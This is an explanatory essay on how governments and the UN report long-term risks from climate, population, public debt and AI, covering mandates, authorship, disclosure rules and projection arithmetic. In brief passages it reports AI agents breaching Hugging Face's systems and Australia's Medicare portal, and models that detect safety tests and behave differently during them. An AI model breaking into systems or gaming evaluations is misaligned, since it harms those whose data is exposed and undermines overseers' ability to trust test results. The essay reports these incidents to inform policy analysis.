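# Reporting long-term risks from AI to governments and the public

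## What a long-horizon risk report is

A long-horizon risk report is a published assessment of harms that may develop over roughly a decade or more, written for decision-makers, the public or both. The best-known cover climate change, ageing populations and public debt. The United Nations published its first population projections in 1951, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article about the UN, and its demographers have revised them since. Governments now ask for similar work on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. They called for an international assessment of its risks at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. A separate body, under the UN, published its first report in July 2026.

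### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

People use these words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about risk reports. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, if a couple saves £500 a month for five years towards a deposit on a flat, they will have £30,000, ignoring interest. They can make this projection without believing that they will keep saving.

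A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, all things considered. A couple trying to save £30,000 by a set date might put their chance of success at 40%, because their car is old and they skipped four payments last year. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually one of a set and often without a probability. In one scenario, one of them loses her job in the second year, they move in with her parents and stop paying rent, and they end up saving faster than before. Even if they don't know how likely this is, it can prompt them to find out whether her parents have a spare room.

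Climate reports consist largely of projections. The UN Environment Programme calculated in October 2026 that the world will warm by 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or by 2.6°C if countries carry out their existing pledges in full, according to The Straits Times' *UN sees higher global warming, even in best-case scenario*. Neither figure is a claim about which policies countries will actually follow. The same UN report contains a trickier number. In its most ambitious scenario, temperatures have roughly a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. That looks like a forecast, but it is a probability inside a scenario. To turn it into a forecast, a reader has to supply the chance that the scenario itself comes about:

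P(return to 1.5°C) = P(return, if the scenario happens) × P(scenario happens) + P(return, if it does not) × P(it does not)

If a reader gives the scenario a 10% chance and thinks warming cannot return to 1.5°C without it, the forecast for a return is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The 10% is an illustration, but low values are easy to defend because the scenario requires emissions to fall 18% below their 2025 level by 2030, and current national plans would cut them by 5% to 8%.

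### Kinds of risk, kinds of doubt

An acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood. A chronic risk is a lasting pressure that erodes security, society or the economy. Antimicrobial resistance is a standard example of a chronic risk, and it can worsen an acute one by making an outbreak of infectious disease harder to contain. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which counts AI among its 26 chronic risks, concludes that traditional probabilistic assessment works less well for risks of this kind. It suits a flood because an official can ask how probable a severe flood is in the next five years and how much damage it would do. Antimicrobial resistance has already started, so there is no single event to put a probability on, and an assessment has to consider how far it will go and what else it will make worse.

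AI poses both acute risks, such as a cyberattack by an AI system, and chronic ones, such as a slow loss of critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. There is some early evidence of this loss.

Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the outcomes that matter. The course of AI is deeply uncertain in this sense, unlike the number of 70-year-olds in 2050, because those people are already alive and demographers agree on how to project their numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. It also describes a basic disagreement among economists about jobs. Some expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages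 significantly. More data on last year's labour market will not settle this quickly, because the economists disagree about how the economy will respond to a technology that does not fully exist yet.

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence and agreement behind a statement are. Someone who knows nothing about football might give 50% to a fair coin landing heads and 50% to the home side winning a match. The likelihoods are equal, but only the coin's deserves any confidence. The same problem arises on a larger scale in risk reports. In 2024 the UN put the chance that world population will peak this century at about 80%. A decade earlier its estimate had been around 30%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The UN now expects an earlier peak partly because of lower fertility in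 some of the largest countries, especially China. Readers in 2014 could not tell from the likelihood alone how far ten more years of births might move it, which is the sort of thing a statement of confidence is for.

### The main families of report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body through which scientists review climate research for governments, finished its sixth assessment in 2023 and is working on its seventh. The UN Environment Programme publishes a shorter report on emissions every year. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the standard work on population, covers 237 countries or areas. Budget watchdogs such as the US Congressional Budget Office and the UK Office for Budget Responsibility project public debt. National assessments of chronic risk are newer. The UK Government published its first dedicated assessment of medium- to long-term risks in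 July 2025.

The two leading reports on long-term AI risk are both from 2026. Independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The *Preliminary Report* comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

| Family | Example and publisher | Time span | Main method | Update interval |
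|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate assessments | Assessment Reports, IPCC | To 2100, with some results beyond | Literature review; climate models run on different emissions pathways | Five to eight years |
| Climate assessments | Emissions report, UN Environment Programme | To 2100 | Warming projected from policies and pledges | Yearly |
| Population projections | *World Population Prospects*, UN Population Division | To 2100 | Each age group carried forward using assumed births, deaths and migration | Two to three years |
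| Long-term fiscal reports | Congressional Budget Office; Office for Budget Responsibility | 30 years (US); 50 years (UK) | Spending, revenue and debt projected under current policy | One to two years |
| National assessments of chronic risk | *Chronic Risks Analysis*, UK Government | No fixed end; its planning exercise runs to 20 years and beyond | Literature review, futures workshops, mapping of links between risks | Next edition promised before the current Parliament ends |
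| AI assessments | *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues | To 2030 | Literature review, expert forecasts, scenarios | Yearly, with interim updates |
| AI assessments | *Preliminary Report*, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No end date | Review of evidence by the 40 members | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

Nater (2024), writing for the campaign group Population Connection, says the UN population report usually comes out every two to three years, so the next edition would be due in 2026 or 2027. [Re]Group reports that UN budget cuts have delayed it until 2027, so the 2024 figures remain the latest.

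AI reports stand out for their time spans. Reports on climate, population and public debt cover 30 to nearly 80 years. Bengio and colleagues stop at 2030, less than five years after they published, even though they brought in outside forecasters and used scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The UN Panel expects the field to "ultimately" produce self-improving systems but gives no date. It also expects AI agents to "soon" take on tasks that occupy a programmer for days or weeks, again without naming a year. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Panel describes its purpose as helping governments act over the coming months and years.

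There is a decent case for keeping AI forecasts shorter than those in demography or climate science. Demographers can forecast far ahead because populations change slowly, and climate scientists can because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Nobody has found a comparable source of inertia in AI. If experts cannot rule out either a plateau or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress before 2030, a central estimate for 2060 would be of little use.

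But several of the harms in these reports develop slowly, including weaker demand for young workers, the concentration of computing power in two countries, and growing dependence on AI companions. An outlook that ends in 2030 is not much use to a government deciding how to educate a child born in 2026, who will be only four by then. Older fields were also slow to adopt long time spans. UN demographers projected population only to 2050 until their 2010 revision, which ran to 2100, according to the encyclopaedia article *World Population Prospects*.

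### The evidence dilemma

AI in late 2026 is changing so fast that any report on it looks dated. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN Panel, and the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. In July the Panel reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for general-purpose models, up from 8% sixteen months earlier. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

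Both international reports call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma", but they describe it differently. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN Panel stresses the risk of waiting, arguing that policymakers need evidence to decide but may get it too late. This wording favours early action because it leaves out the harm of acting wrongly. The shared phrase should not count as two independent findings, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the Panel behind the second.

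The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on evidence published before December 2025. If its successor appears in February 2027, governments will by then be relying on evidence at least 14 months old. In 14 months, the length of task that AI can complete grows fourfold if it doubles every seven months, and about elevenfold if it doubles every four. World population, by contrast, grows by less than 1% a year, so it changes little even if demographers go three years between reports. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged that their own series lags behind AI progress, and they published two interim updates in 2025.

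The Hugging Face breach shows how important evidence can arrive between editions of a report. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path back. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the UN Panel's first thematic brief, which was on the breach. In it, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because people did stop the agents. But a minister who had read only the February report would have had a more reassuring picture than the facts supported by September.

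Waiting may not produce the evidence. The UN Panel points out that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what government experts see. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently during it, so a clean result may mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test. The Panel nonetheless calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. Its remedies include harder tests built around realistic tasks, study of what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. All of these cost money, and some need access that companies would have to grant.

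### Warning, supporting a decision, holding to account

People want risk reports to do three different jobs, and a design that suits one tends to spoil another.

A warning has to reach people who are not paying attention. It can focus on the worst plausible outcome, and it should come early, when the evidence is still thin. Bengio gave such a warning at the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, in a statement that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued on 1 July 2026. He said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is clear enough as a warning, but it contains no date, no probability and nothing a finance ministry could use to estimate costs.

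A report meant to support a decision has to cover more than a warning does. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the Panel that its work would help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and from there to workable solutions. A minister choosing between two policies needs to know what follows from each, including the benefits she would give up and the moderate outcomes that a warning leaves out. Projections suit her well because they describe what would happen if a given policy were adopted.

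"We can no longer say we did not know," António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the July launch, as UN News (2026) reported. That statement can help hold governments accountable only if someone can show, years later, what a government knew, promised and did. Reports therefore need dated statements and the same measures in every edition. The UN Environment Programme's emissions figures do this well. Its best case requires an 18% cut by 2030, while national plans would deliver 5% to 8%, and any journalist can ask a minister about that gap. The two AI reports don't recommend policies, which protects their authors' independence but leaves critics with no target to measure a government against.

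The aims of a long-horizon risk report can conflict in practice. If a warning leads a government to prevent the harm, an auditor ten years later may mistake it for a failed forecast. Adding "if policy does not change" to the claim solves this but weakens the headline. Choosing the scope creates a conflict too. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects covered in 2025, such as bias, privacy and copyright. This was a reasonable way to help policymakers where the least is known, but readers could no longer use the series to track how governments had handled the dropped subjects.

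Who should write the report also depends on its purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* observes that governments grant legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities. Scientific credibility, however, depends on freedom to present evidence that governments find uncomfortable. If a report is meant to support decisions, officials need to be involved enough to explain what they are deciding, but if it is meant to hold them to account, they need to be kept well away from the draft.

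## Deciding the time span, the authors and their access to information

A legislature or government usually decides how far ahead a risk report will look, who will write it and what information the writers may see. These choices are made before the writers begin reviewing evidence, and they limit what the report can find. For example, a report that covers only the years up to 2030 will not describe a harm that arrives in 2035, and writers restricted to published papers will miss whatever companies have not disclosed.

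### How far ahead to look

One way to choose a report's time span is to work out when the decision it serves will have its effects. For example, a health ministry might decide in 2027 how many radiologists to train. In Britain, it takes about twelve years to turn a school-leaver into a consultant radiologist, a senior doctor who interprets medical scans, so the decision would first affect the service around 2039 and would shape it for decades after that. The ministry therefore needs a view of how well AI will read scans in 2039. For AI, however, this method tends to produce a span longer than anyone can forecast. It also leaves out harms that no ministry has a pending decision about. Other decisions about AI, such as ordering a company to withdraw a dangerous model, take effect within days, so a report for a whole government needs more than one time span.

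Another approach matches the span to the speed of the hazard. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the US research institute RAND, put the yearly chance of a volcanic supereruption at 0.0067%, or about one every 15,000 years. Over a span of n years, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.000067)ⁿ

That comes to 0.2% over 30 years and 0.7% over 100. Either span gives readers almost the same information here, because the yearly chance is constant and they can convert one figure into the other.

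The conversion doesn't work for AI. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about risks between 2025 and 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts saw a 20% chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. If the yearly chance were constant, it would be 4.4%, and the 30-year chance would be 74%. Someone could easily accept the 20% figure and reject the 74% figure, because both the systems and the safeguards will change. A 30-year total covers the years that a five-year span misses, but it doesn't show when the risk is highest. A minister would want to know whether a 20% chance over 30 years falls almost entirely in the first five years or the last five.

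Legislators can also fix the period in law. The authors then cannot shorten it to avoid an awkward subject, and readers can compare one edition with the next. The drawback is that the same period has to apply to hazards as different as asteroids and AI.

### Thirty years, by Act of Congress

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to four congressional committees within a year, and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. It must also forecast whether that risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and list even very unlikely threats.

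The Secretary has to explain what limited the assessment, and how research, money or new legal powers could remove those limits. This provision is worth copying because it gives the authors a way to tell Congress what they were unable to find out.

The Act refers to threats from "emerging technologies" without naming AI, but the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* on the bill gave AI as an example. RAND, which carried out the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, took the phrase to cover AI and synthetic biology. It reviewed only unclassified, non-sensitive literature. The assessment was due in December 2023, but the department released it around the end of October 2024, judging by the date given in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024).

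Congress had asked for probabilities, but Willis and colleagues gave none for AI, describing the likelihood as deeply uncertain. They explained that the evidence was too sparse and that even a structured survey of experts would probably be inadequate for such a new risk. They also objected to ranking hazards by probability, because the estimates would rest on such different kinds of evidence. They had return periods for asteroids and volcanoes, while published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to above 80%.

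That was a defensible reading of the Act, which asks for separate estimates of each threat only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". The report found inadequate evidence that AI would lead to a global catastrophe within its time frame. A hurried official could take that to mean there is no such risk for 30 years, although a footnote elsewhere warns that low confidence is not a proxy for low probability. The report is also unclear about whether the risk is growing. Its table of changes over the next decade marks AI risk as "increasing", while the accompanying text calls the change difficult to determine with any confidence.

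The team also judged response and recovery "inapplicable" to AI because nobody could define the paths to catastrophe well enough to plan for the aftermath. This left little for the Federal Emergency Management Agency to use, though it co-led the assessment and works mainly on response and recovery.

The ten-year interval between reports is a bigger problem than the 30-year span each one covers. The next report is due in December 2033. A decade between reports is fine for assessing volcanic risk, but AI risks change faster. The 2024 chapter on AI illustrated the danger of errors with a lawyer who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT made up, and the Hugging Face breach came less than two years after the chapter was published. Congress could keep the 30-year span and ask for the AI chapter annually.

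### How long a mandate lasts

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required departments across government to publish a Long-term Insights Briefing at least once every three years, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Long-term insights briefings* (2026). The briefings covered "medium and long-term" trends, risks and opportunities, and included impartial analysis and policy options. The law did not specify how many years ahead they had to look, and the head of each department chose the topics.

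The arrangement lasted for one full round. New Zealand's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026*, in force since 3 June 2026, replaced it with a single briefing every three years from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the broadcaster RNZ, 34 departments each had to produce a briefing under the old rule, which works out at about eleven a year.

There is a reasonable argument for covering AI in a single briefing, because its effects on jobs, schools and hospitals fall under different departments, and each might describe its own part and assume that another had covered the rest. The Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group, argued in its *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings* that centralising the work would concentrate control and narrow the range of insights. It proposed a compromise in which departments would lead briefings for each sector and the Prime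 Minister's department would coordinate them, which would have kept several authors while reducing duplication. Under the new law, a subject left out of one briefing may wait three years for the next.

A parliamentary committee heard from 94 submitters on the bill, of whom 68 opposed it and 5 supported it (New Zealand Parliament, 2025). Those figures are weak evidence about the briefings because most submissions concerned the bill's removal of diversity provisions, according to RNZ (2025). However, the committee did list long-term focus among the main themes.

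As safeguards, the new law requires the head of the Prime Minister's department to give the briefing independently of all ministers and to consult the public on a draft. But the same Act requires the Public Service Commissioner to consult the relevant minister when reviewing a chief executive's performance, and to consider the minister's recommendations, so an official writing independently could still be thinking about the next review.

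Global Trends, the US intelligence community's long-range series, ended much faster. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column on QOSHE by the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar, the series began in 1997, and a new edition came out every four or five years and covered the next 15 to 20 years. The 2021 edition was the first to discuss existential risk, and the Senate cited it in support of the 2022 Act.

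On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation of her office, the ODNI, in a news release (ODNI, 2025). She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the Global Trends series, and stopped an edition that its staff had already drafted. The official reason, given in the ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, was that her team found that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* relays a different account from former officials, who told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

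The fact sheet does not identify a single breached standard or faulty passage, so outsiders cannot check the charge. It also combines two different complaints. Breaking analytic standards is a fault in any report, but a 20-year outlook has to be free to clash with a president's priorities, because some of those priorities will turn out to be wrong. The ODNI did continue its short-range work, and published its annual threat assessment the following March (ODNI, 2026).

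The two cases suggest that a law can slow the end of a mandate but does not guarantee its survival. New Zealand's departmental briefings were required by statute, and ending them took ten months, a committee inquiry and three readings in Parliament. Global Trends lost both its authors and its next edition through a single announcement.

### The UN Panel's constitution

The UN General Assembly set up the UN Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus in August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of the resolution, gives the panel's 40 experts three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all members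 must keep disclosing any conflicts of interest.

The Assembly's consensus ended when it had to approve the Panel's members. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's reported role in managing a leading state-owned bank.

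The United States also complained, according to the Inquirer, about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes an open call with published criteria that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The complaint still has some merit, because UN bodies cut the 2,600 names to 40 internally. Britain's suggestion would make the next stage more transparent. It asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

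The resolution limits the UN Panel to non-military uses of AI, presumably because many governments would not have accepted a wider scope. This excludes some of the worst cases. Willis and colleagues thought AI could contribute to nuclear war by giving a commander a false warning, or by persuading a government that it could destroy a rival's weapons in a first strike, and the Panel cannot assess either scenario. The line between military and non-military uses is also hard to draw, since a system that finds flaws in hospital software for a security firm can find the same flaws for an army. Readers need a reminder on the first page that the Panel's account of AI risk omits military uses, or they may think it is complete.

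The resolution doesn't specify a time span, so nobody on the Panel has a formal reason to look ten years ahead. The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the Panel continues on its present terms, and the current members' appointments end in February 2029, so none of them can count on still being there to answer for a ten-year claim.

| Mandate | Time span | Interval | Authors | Position in December 2026 |
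|---|---|---|---|---|
| US catastrophic risk assessment | 30 years, with a 10-year forecast of the trend | 10 years | RAND, for the Department of Homeland Security | Next report due December 2033 |
| New Zealand's briefings | "Medium and long-term" | 3 years | Civil servants, once in 34 departments and now in one | First single briefing due by the end of May 2029 |
| Global Trends | 15 to 20 years | 4 or 5 years | US intelligence staff | Ended August 2025 |
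| UN Panel on AI | None set | Yearly, with optional briefs | 40 appointed experts | Possible review in 2027 |

### Who should write it

Government staff know which decisions are coming and what their ministers will need, and they can read classified material. But they are poorly placed to deliver unwelcome findings, as the last Global Trends draft showed. Few governments employ many people who have trained a frontier model.

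Independent scientists have the technical knowledge, and a minister cannot abolish their jobs so easily. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main example of a report on AI by such scientists. Their weakness is legitimacy, because a government that dislikes what they write can reply that nobody elected or appointed them. They may also have worked for the AI companies they assess, or hope to, so they face pressure from companies rather than from ministers. Disclosure rules like the UN's help by revealing these conflicts of interest, but they do not remove them.

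Members whom governments nominate or appoint carry more authority. The Panel's supporters can cite the 117 votes for its members, and a country that voted for them will find it awkward to dismiss their findings later. The nominations can be political, as Ukraine's objection showed. But once appointed, the members have considerable freedom, since the United Nations states that their findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments have more control over the IPCC, because they approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes the text harder for them to disown, but it also takes longer to agree and is sometimes blander.

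RAND's arrangement falls in between. A department commissioned and paid for the report, but researchers outside the civil service wrote it, and it carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official opinion. The department still controlled when the report became public.

Reports on AI would probably work best if scientists controlled the text, officials set out at the start which decisions they face, and the law fixed the publication date. Officials could then influence which questions the report addresses without editing its findings. None of the four mandates in the table includes all three features.

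### What only the developers know

AI developers know how their unreleased models behave, which safety tests those models failed and what went wrong in use. Outside researchers learn most of this only if a developer tells them, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without asking an oil company. So even a well-chosen panel with a sensible time span can miss the most important evidence.

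Three sets of rules now require AI developers to disclose some of this information. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter requirements for those whose yearly revenue is above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with changes that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market.

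| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new office in its Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Routine reporting | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Safety framework, with duties modelled largely on California's | Safety framework; a report on each model, updated at least every six months for the most capable |
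| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports, with redactions; anonymised yearly figures on incidents from 2027 | Framework, with redactions; a yearly report by the new office | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

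Less of this information is public than the table suggests. The most useful document in the table for a long-range report is the summary of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, because it would cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. California exempts these summaries and individual incident reports from public records requests. A national or international panel would need the state to share them in confidence, and SB 53 gives a foreign panel no right to request them.

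Evidence of an AI incident can reach a government months after the event. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

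The deadlines above would have shortened that delay from months to days if they had applied, but they might not have. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident when it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that only exposed data would not normally qualify. The deadlines also run from when the developer discovers or determines that an incident has happened, so a slow internal investigation can take weeks without breaking the rules. Reports go to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and none of the three sets of rules requires a developer to notify the country attacked by its agent.

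The delay also affected risk reporting. The UN Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, at most a few weeks after the breach. Australia could not have contributed the case because its government did not know about it. A rule that developers must notify any affected government within days, whether or not anyone was hurt, would close this gap. It would add little work for companies unless such incidents are common, in which case governments need to know about them.

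More reporting by developers will not be enough, since a company can only report what it has noticed and chosen to study. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers. A safe harbour protects people from being sued or prosecuted for testing a system in good faith. People writing risk reports would then have researchers' findings to compare with the developer's account.

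### What to leave out, and how to admit it

A public edition should leave out some evidence, most clearly information that would help someone cause the harm. In 2022, researchers showed that a drug-discovery system could generate new molecules for chemical weapons once they changed its goal to reward toxicity. Willis and colleagues described the method in general terms, quoted a warning that others could easily repeat it, and left out the new molecules, which policymakers didn't need to see.

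Security can also justify withholding information, but often only temporarily. If a report's authors know of a flaw in software that hospitals still use, they should wait until the supplier has fixed it and then publish. Intelligence sources may need protection for much longer. Commercial secrecy is the justification most open to abuse. A company has a fair claim to protect the details of how it trained a model, since a rival could copy them, but a much weaker claim to withhold the number of safety tests the model failed, which would mainly embarrass it. The authors should publish unless someone can name a specific thing that an attacker or competitor could do with the information that they cannot do already.

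Leaving information out of a report without saying so does more damage than disclosing the omission, because readers will assume the report is complete. SB 53 handles this fairly well by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. The developer must also keep the full version for five years.

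New Zealand's 2026 Act contains another workable model, although it covers government bans on particular suppliers, not risk reports. If the Public Service Commissioner relies on classified information to restrict a supplier, the notice must normally say so and tell the supplier that it may request a summary. The Commissioner and the agency that holds the information agree on the summary's wording, and may refuse to provide one if any adequate summary would reveal the secret. This gives a veto to the agency with the most reason to withhold information. For risk reports, it would be better to give the final decision to a reviewer who has security clearance and works for neither side.

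Authors who withhold material from a public risk report should include a notice stating what the material is about, why they withheld it, who has read it, when someone will reconsider the decision, and whether the material would make the published conclusion more or less worrying. The last item matters most to readers and is the one authors are most likely to leave out.

Even a bare count of the omitted results helps. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, and the public edition describes 12 of them, all passes. Readers who don't know about the other 8 will put the failure rate at zero. If they learn from a notice that 8 results are missing, they can work out that the true rate is between zero and 40%, and ask the developer why it is so hard to be more precise.

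## Projecting with models of population, public finance and climate

Demographers, budget offices and climate scientists use models to project decades ahead. Each model starts from a quantity that changes slowly and is measurable today: the number of people alive, the money a government owes, or the carbon dioxide in the air. The modeller then applies a rule that calculates next year's figure from this year's, and repeats it for each year the report covers.

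### Counting people forward

Demographers use the cohort-component method to project populations. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. At each step the demographer moves every cohort up one age group, subtracts the people who die, adds or subtracts migrants, and fills the youngest group with new births.

Take an imaginary island of 2,800 people in three age groups, each 25 years wide, so that one step takes 25 years. Of the people under 25, 98% survive into the middle group. Of the middle group, 90% survive into the oldest, and nobody lives past 75. Women have 1.8 children each, which is 0.9 per person if half the islanders are women, and they have them while moving from the youngest group to the middle one. In every step 24 migrants join the middle group, having already had their children. The first step goes like this:

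- Aged 25–49 in 2050: 1,200 × 0.98 + 24 = 1,200
- Aged 50–74 in 2050: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- Aged 0–24 in 2050: 1,200 × 0.9 = 1,080

| Age group | 2025 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 972 | 875 |
| 25–49 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,082 | 977 |
| 50–74 | 600 | 900 | 1,080 | 974 |
| Total | 2,800 | 3,180 | 3,134 | 2,826 |

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without migration. Women on the island have fewer than that throughout, yet the population grows until 2050 because many islanders are young enough to have children and few are near the end of their lives. Demographers call this momentum. In dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says momentum is one reason world population is still rising, even though the average number of children per woman has fallen from four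 in the mid-1970s to about 2.2.

National statisticians do the same calculation for each single year of age. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) expects over 30 million births, over 40 million deaths and net migration of nearly 12 million over the next 50 years, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). On those assumptions, the UK's population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s and falls to about 71.5 million by 2075.

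Population projections work because governments have already counted today's population, and death rates at each age change slowly. Births are harder to project, since demographers know roughly how many women will be of childbearing age in 20 years but not how many children they will want. Migration is the hardest, because a war or a new visa rule can change it within a year. The UK's Office for National Statistics lowered its assumption for net migration by 110,000 people a year between its 2022-based and 2024-based projections. Together with a lower birth rate, this lowered the projected UK population for 2074 by about 10 million.

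### Turning one projection into a range

The UN publishes a low-fertility scenario in which women have, on average, half a child fewer than in its main projection. In this scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. In the main projection, it reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and is still 10.2 billion in 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The comparison shows how much half a child per woman changes the projected population, but not how probable the lower path is.

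To get probabilities, UN demographers fit a statistical model to the fertility history of every country. It estimates how fast fertility falls from high levels, where it tends to settle and how much it fluctuates afterwards. They model life expectancy in a similar way. They then simulate many possible futures for each country and run each one through the cohort-component calculation. The UN publishes the median result as its main projection, along with the ranges that contain the middle 80% and 95% of results.

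Suppose that in each of the first two steps women on the island have 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1 children, with equal probability. That gives nine equally likely futures, with populations in 2075 ranging from 2,661 to 3,662. Without the highest and lowest, the range is 2,796 to 3,473, which contains seven of the nine futures, or 78%. In six of the nine, the population is smaller in 2075 than in 2050, so a demographer would put the chance of a fall at 67%.

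The UN's 80% chance that world population will peak this century is the share of its simulated futures in which a peak occurs. It depends on fertility continuing to behave roughly as it has in the past. If family life is changing in an unprecedented way, the simulations will not include that change, and the published range will be too narrow.

China's population has already fallen below the UN's central projection. Its birth rate in 2025 was 5.6 per 1,000 people, about 10% lower than the 6.2 the UN had expected, according to Wood Mackenzie. Its total population was 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection, a difference of only 0.7%, because one year's births are a small part of a population born over about a century. Errors in projected births therefore have little effect on the total for a decade or two. After that the errors compound, because there are also fewer parents than projected.

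### The arithmetic of public debt

Budget offices start from the demographers' figures. The OBR estimates how much a person of each age costs the state and pays in tax, then multiplies these amounts by the projected number of people of that age. The ONS projects that the UK's median age will rise from 40 to 49 by 2075, which increases projected spending on pensions and health. In the OBR's baseline, public spending excluding debt interest rises from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 49% in 2075–76, while revenue stays at about 41%.

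A single equation turns that gap into debt:

d(t+1) = d(t) × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + p

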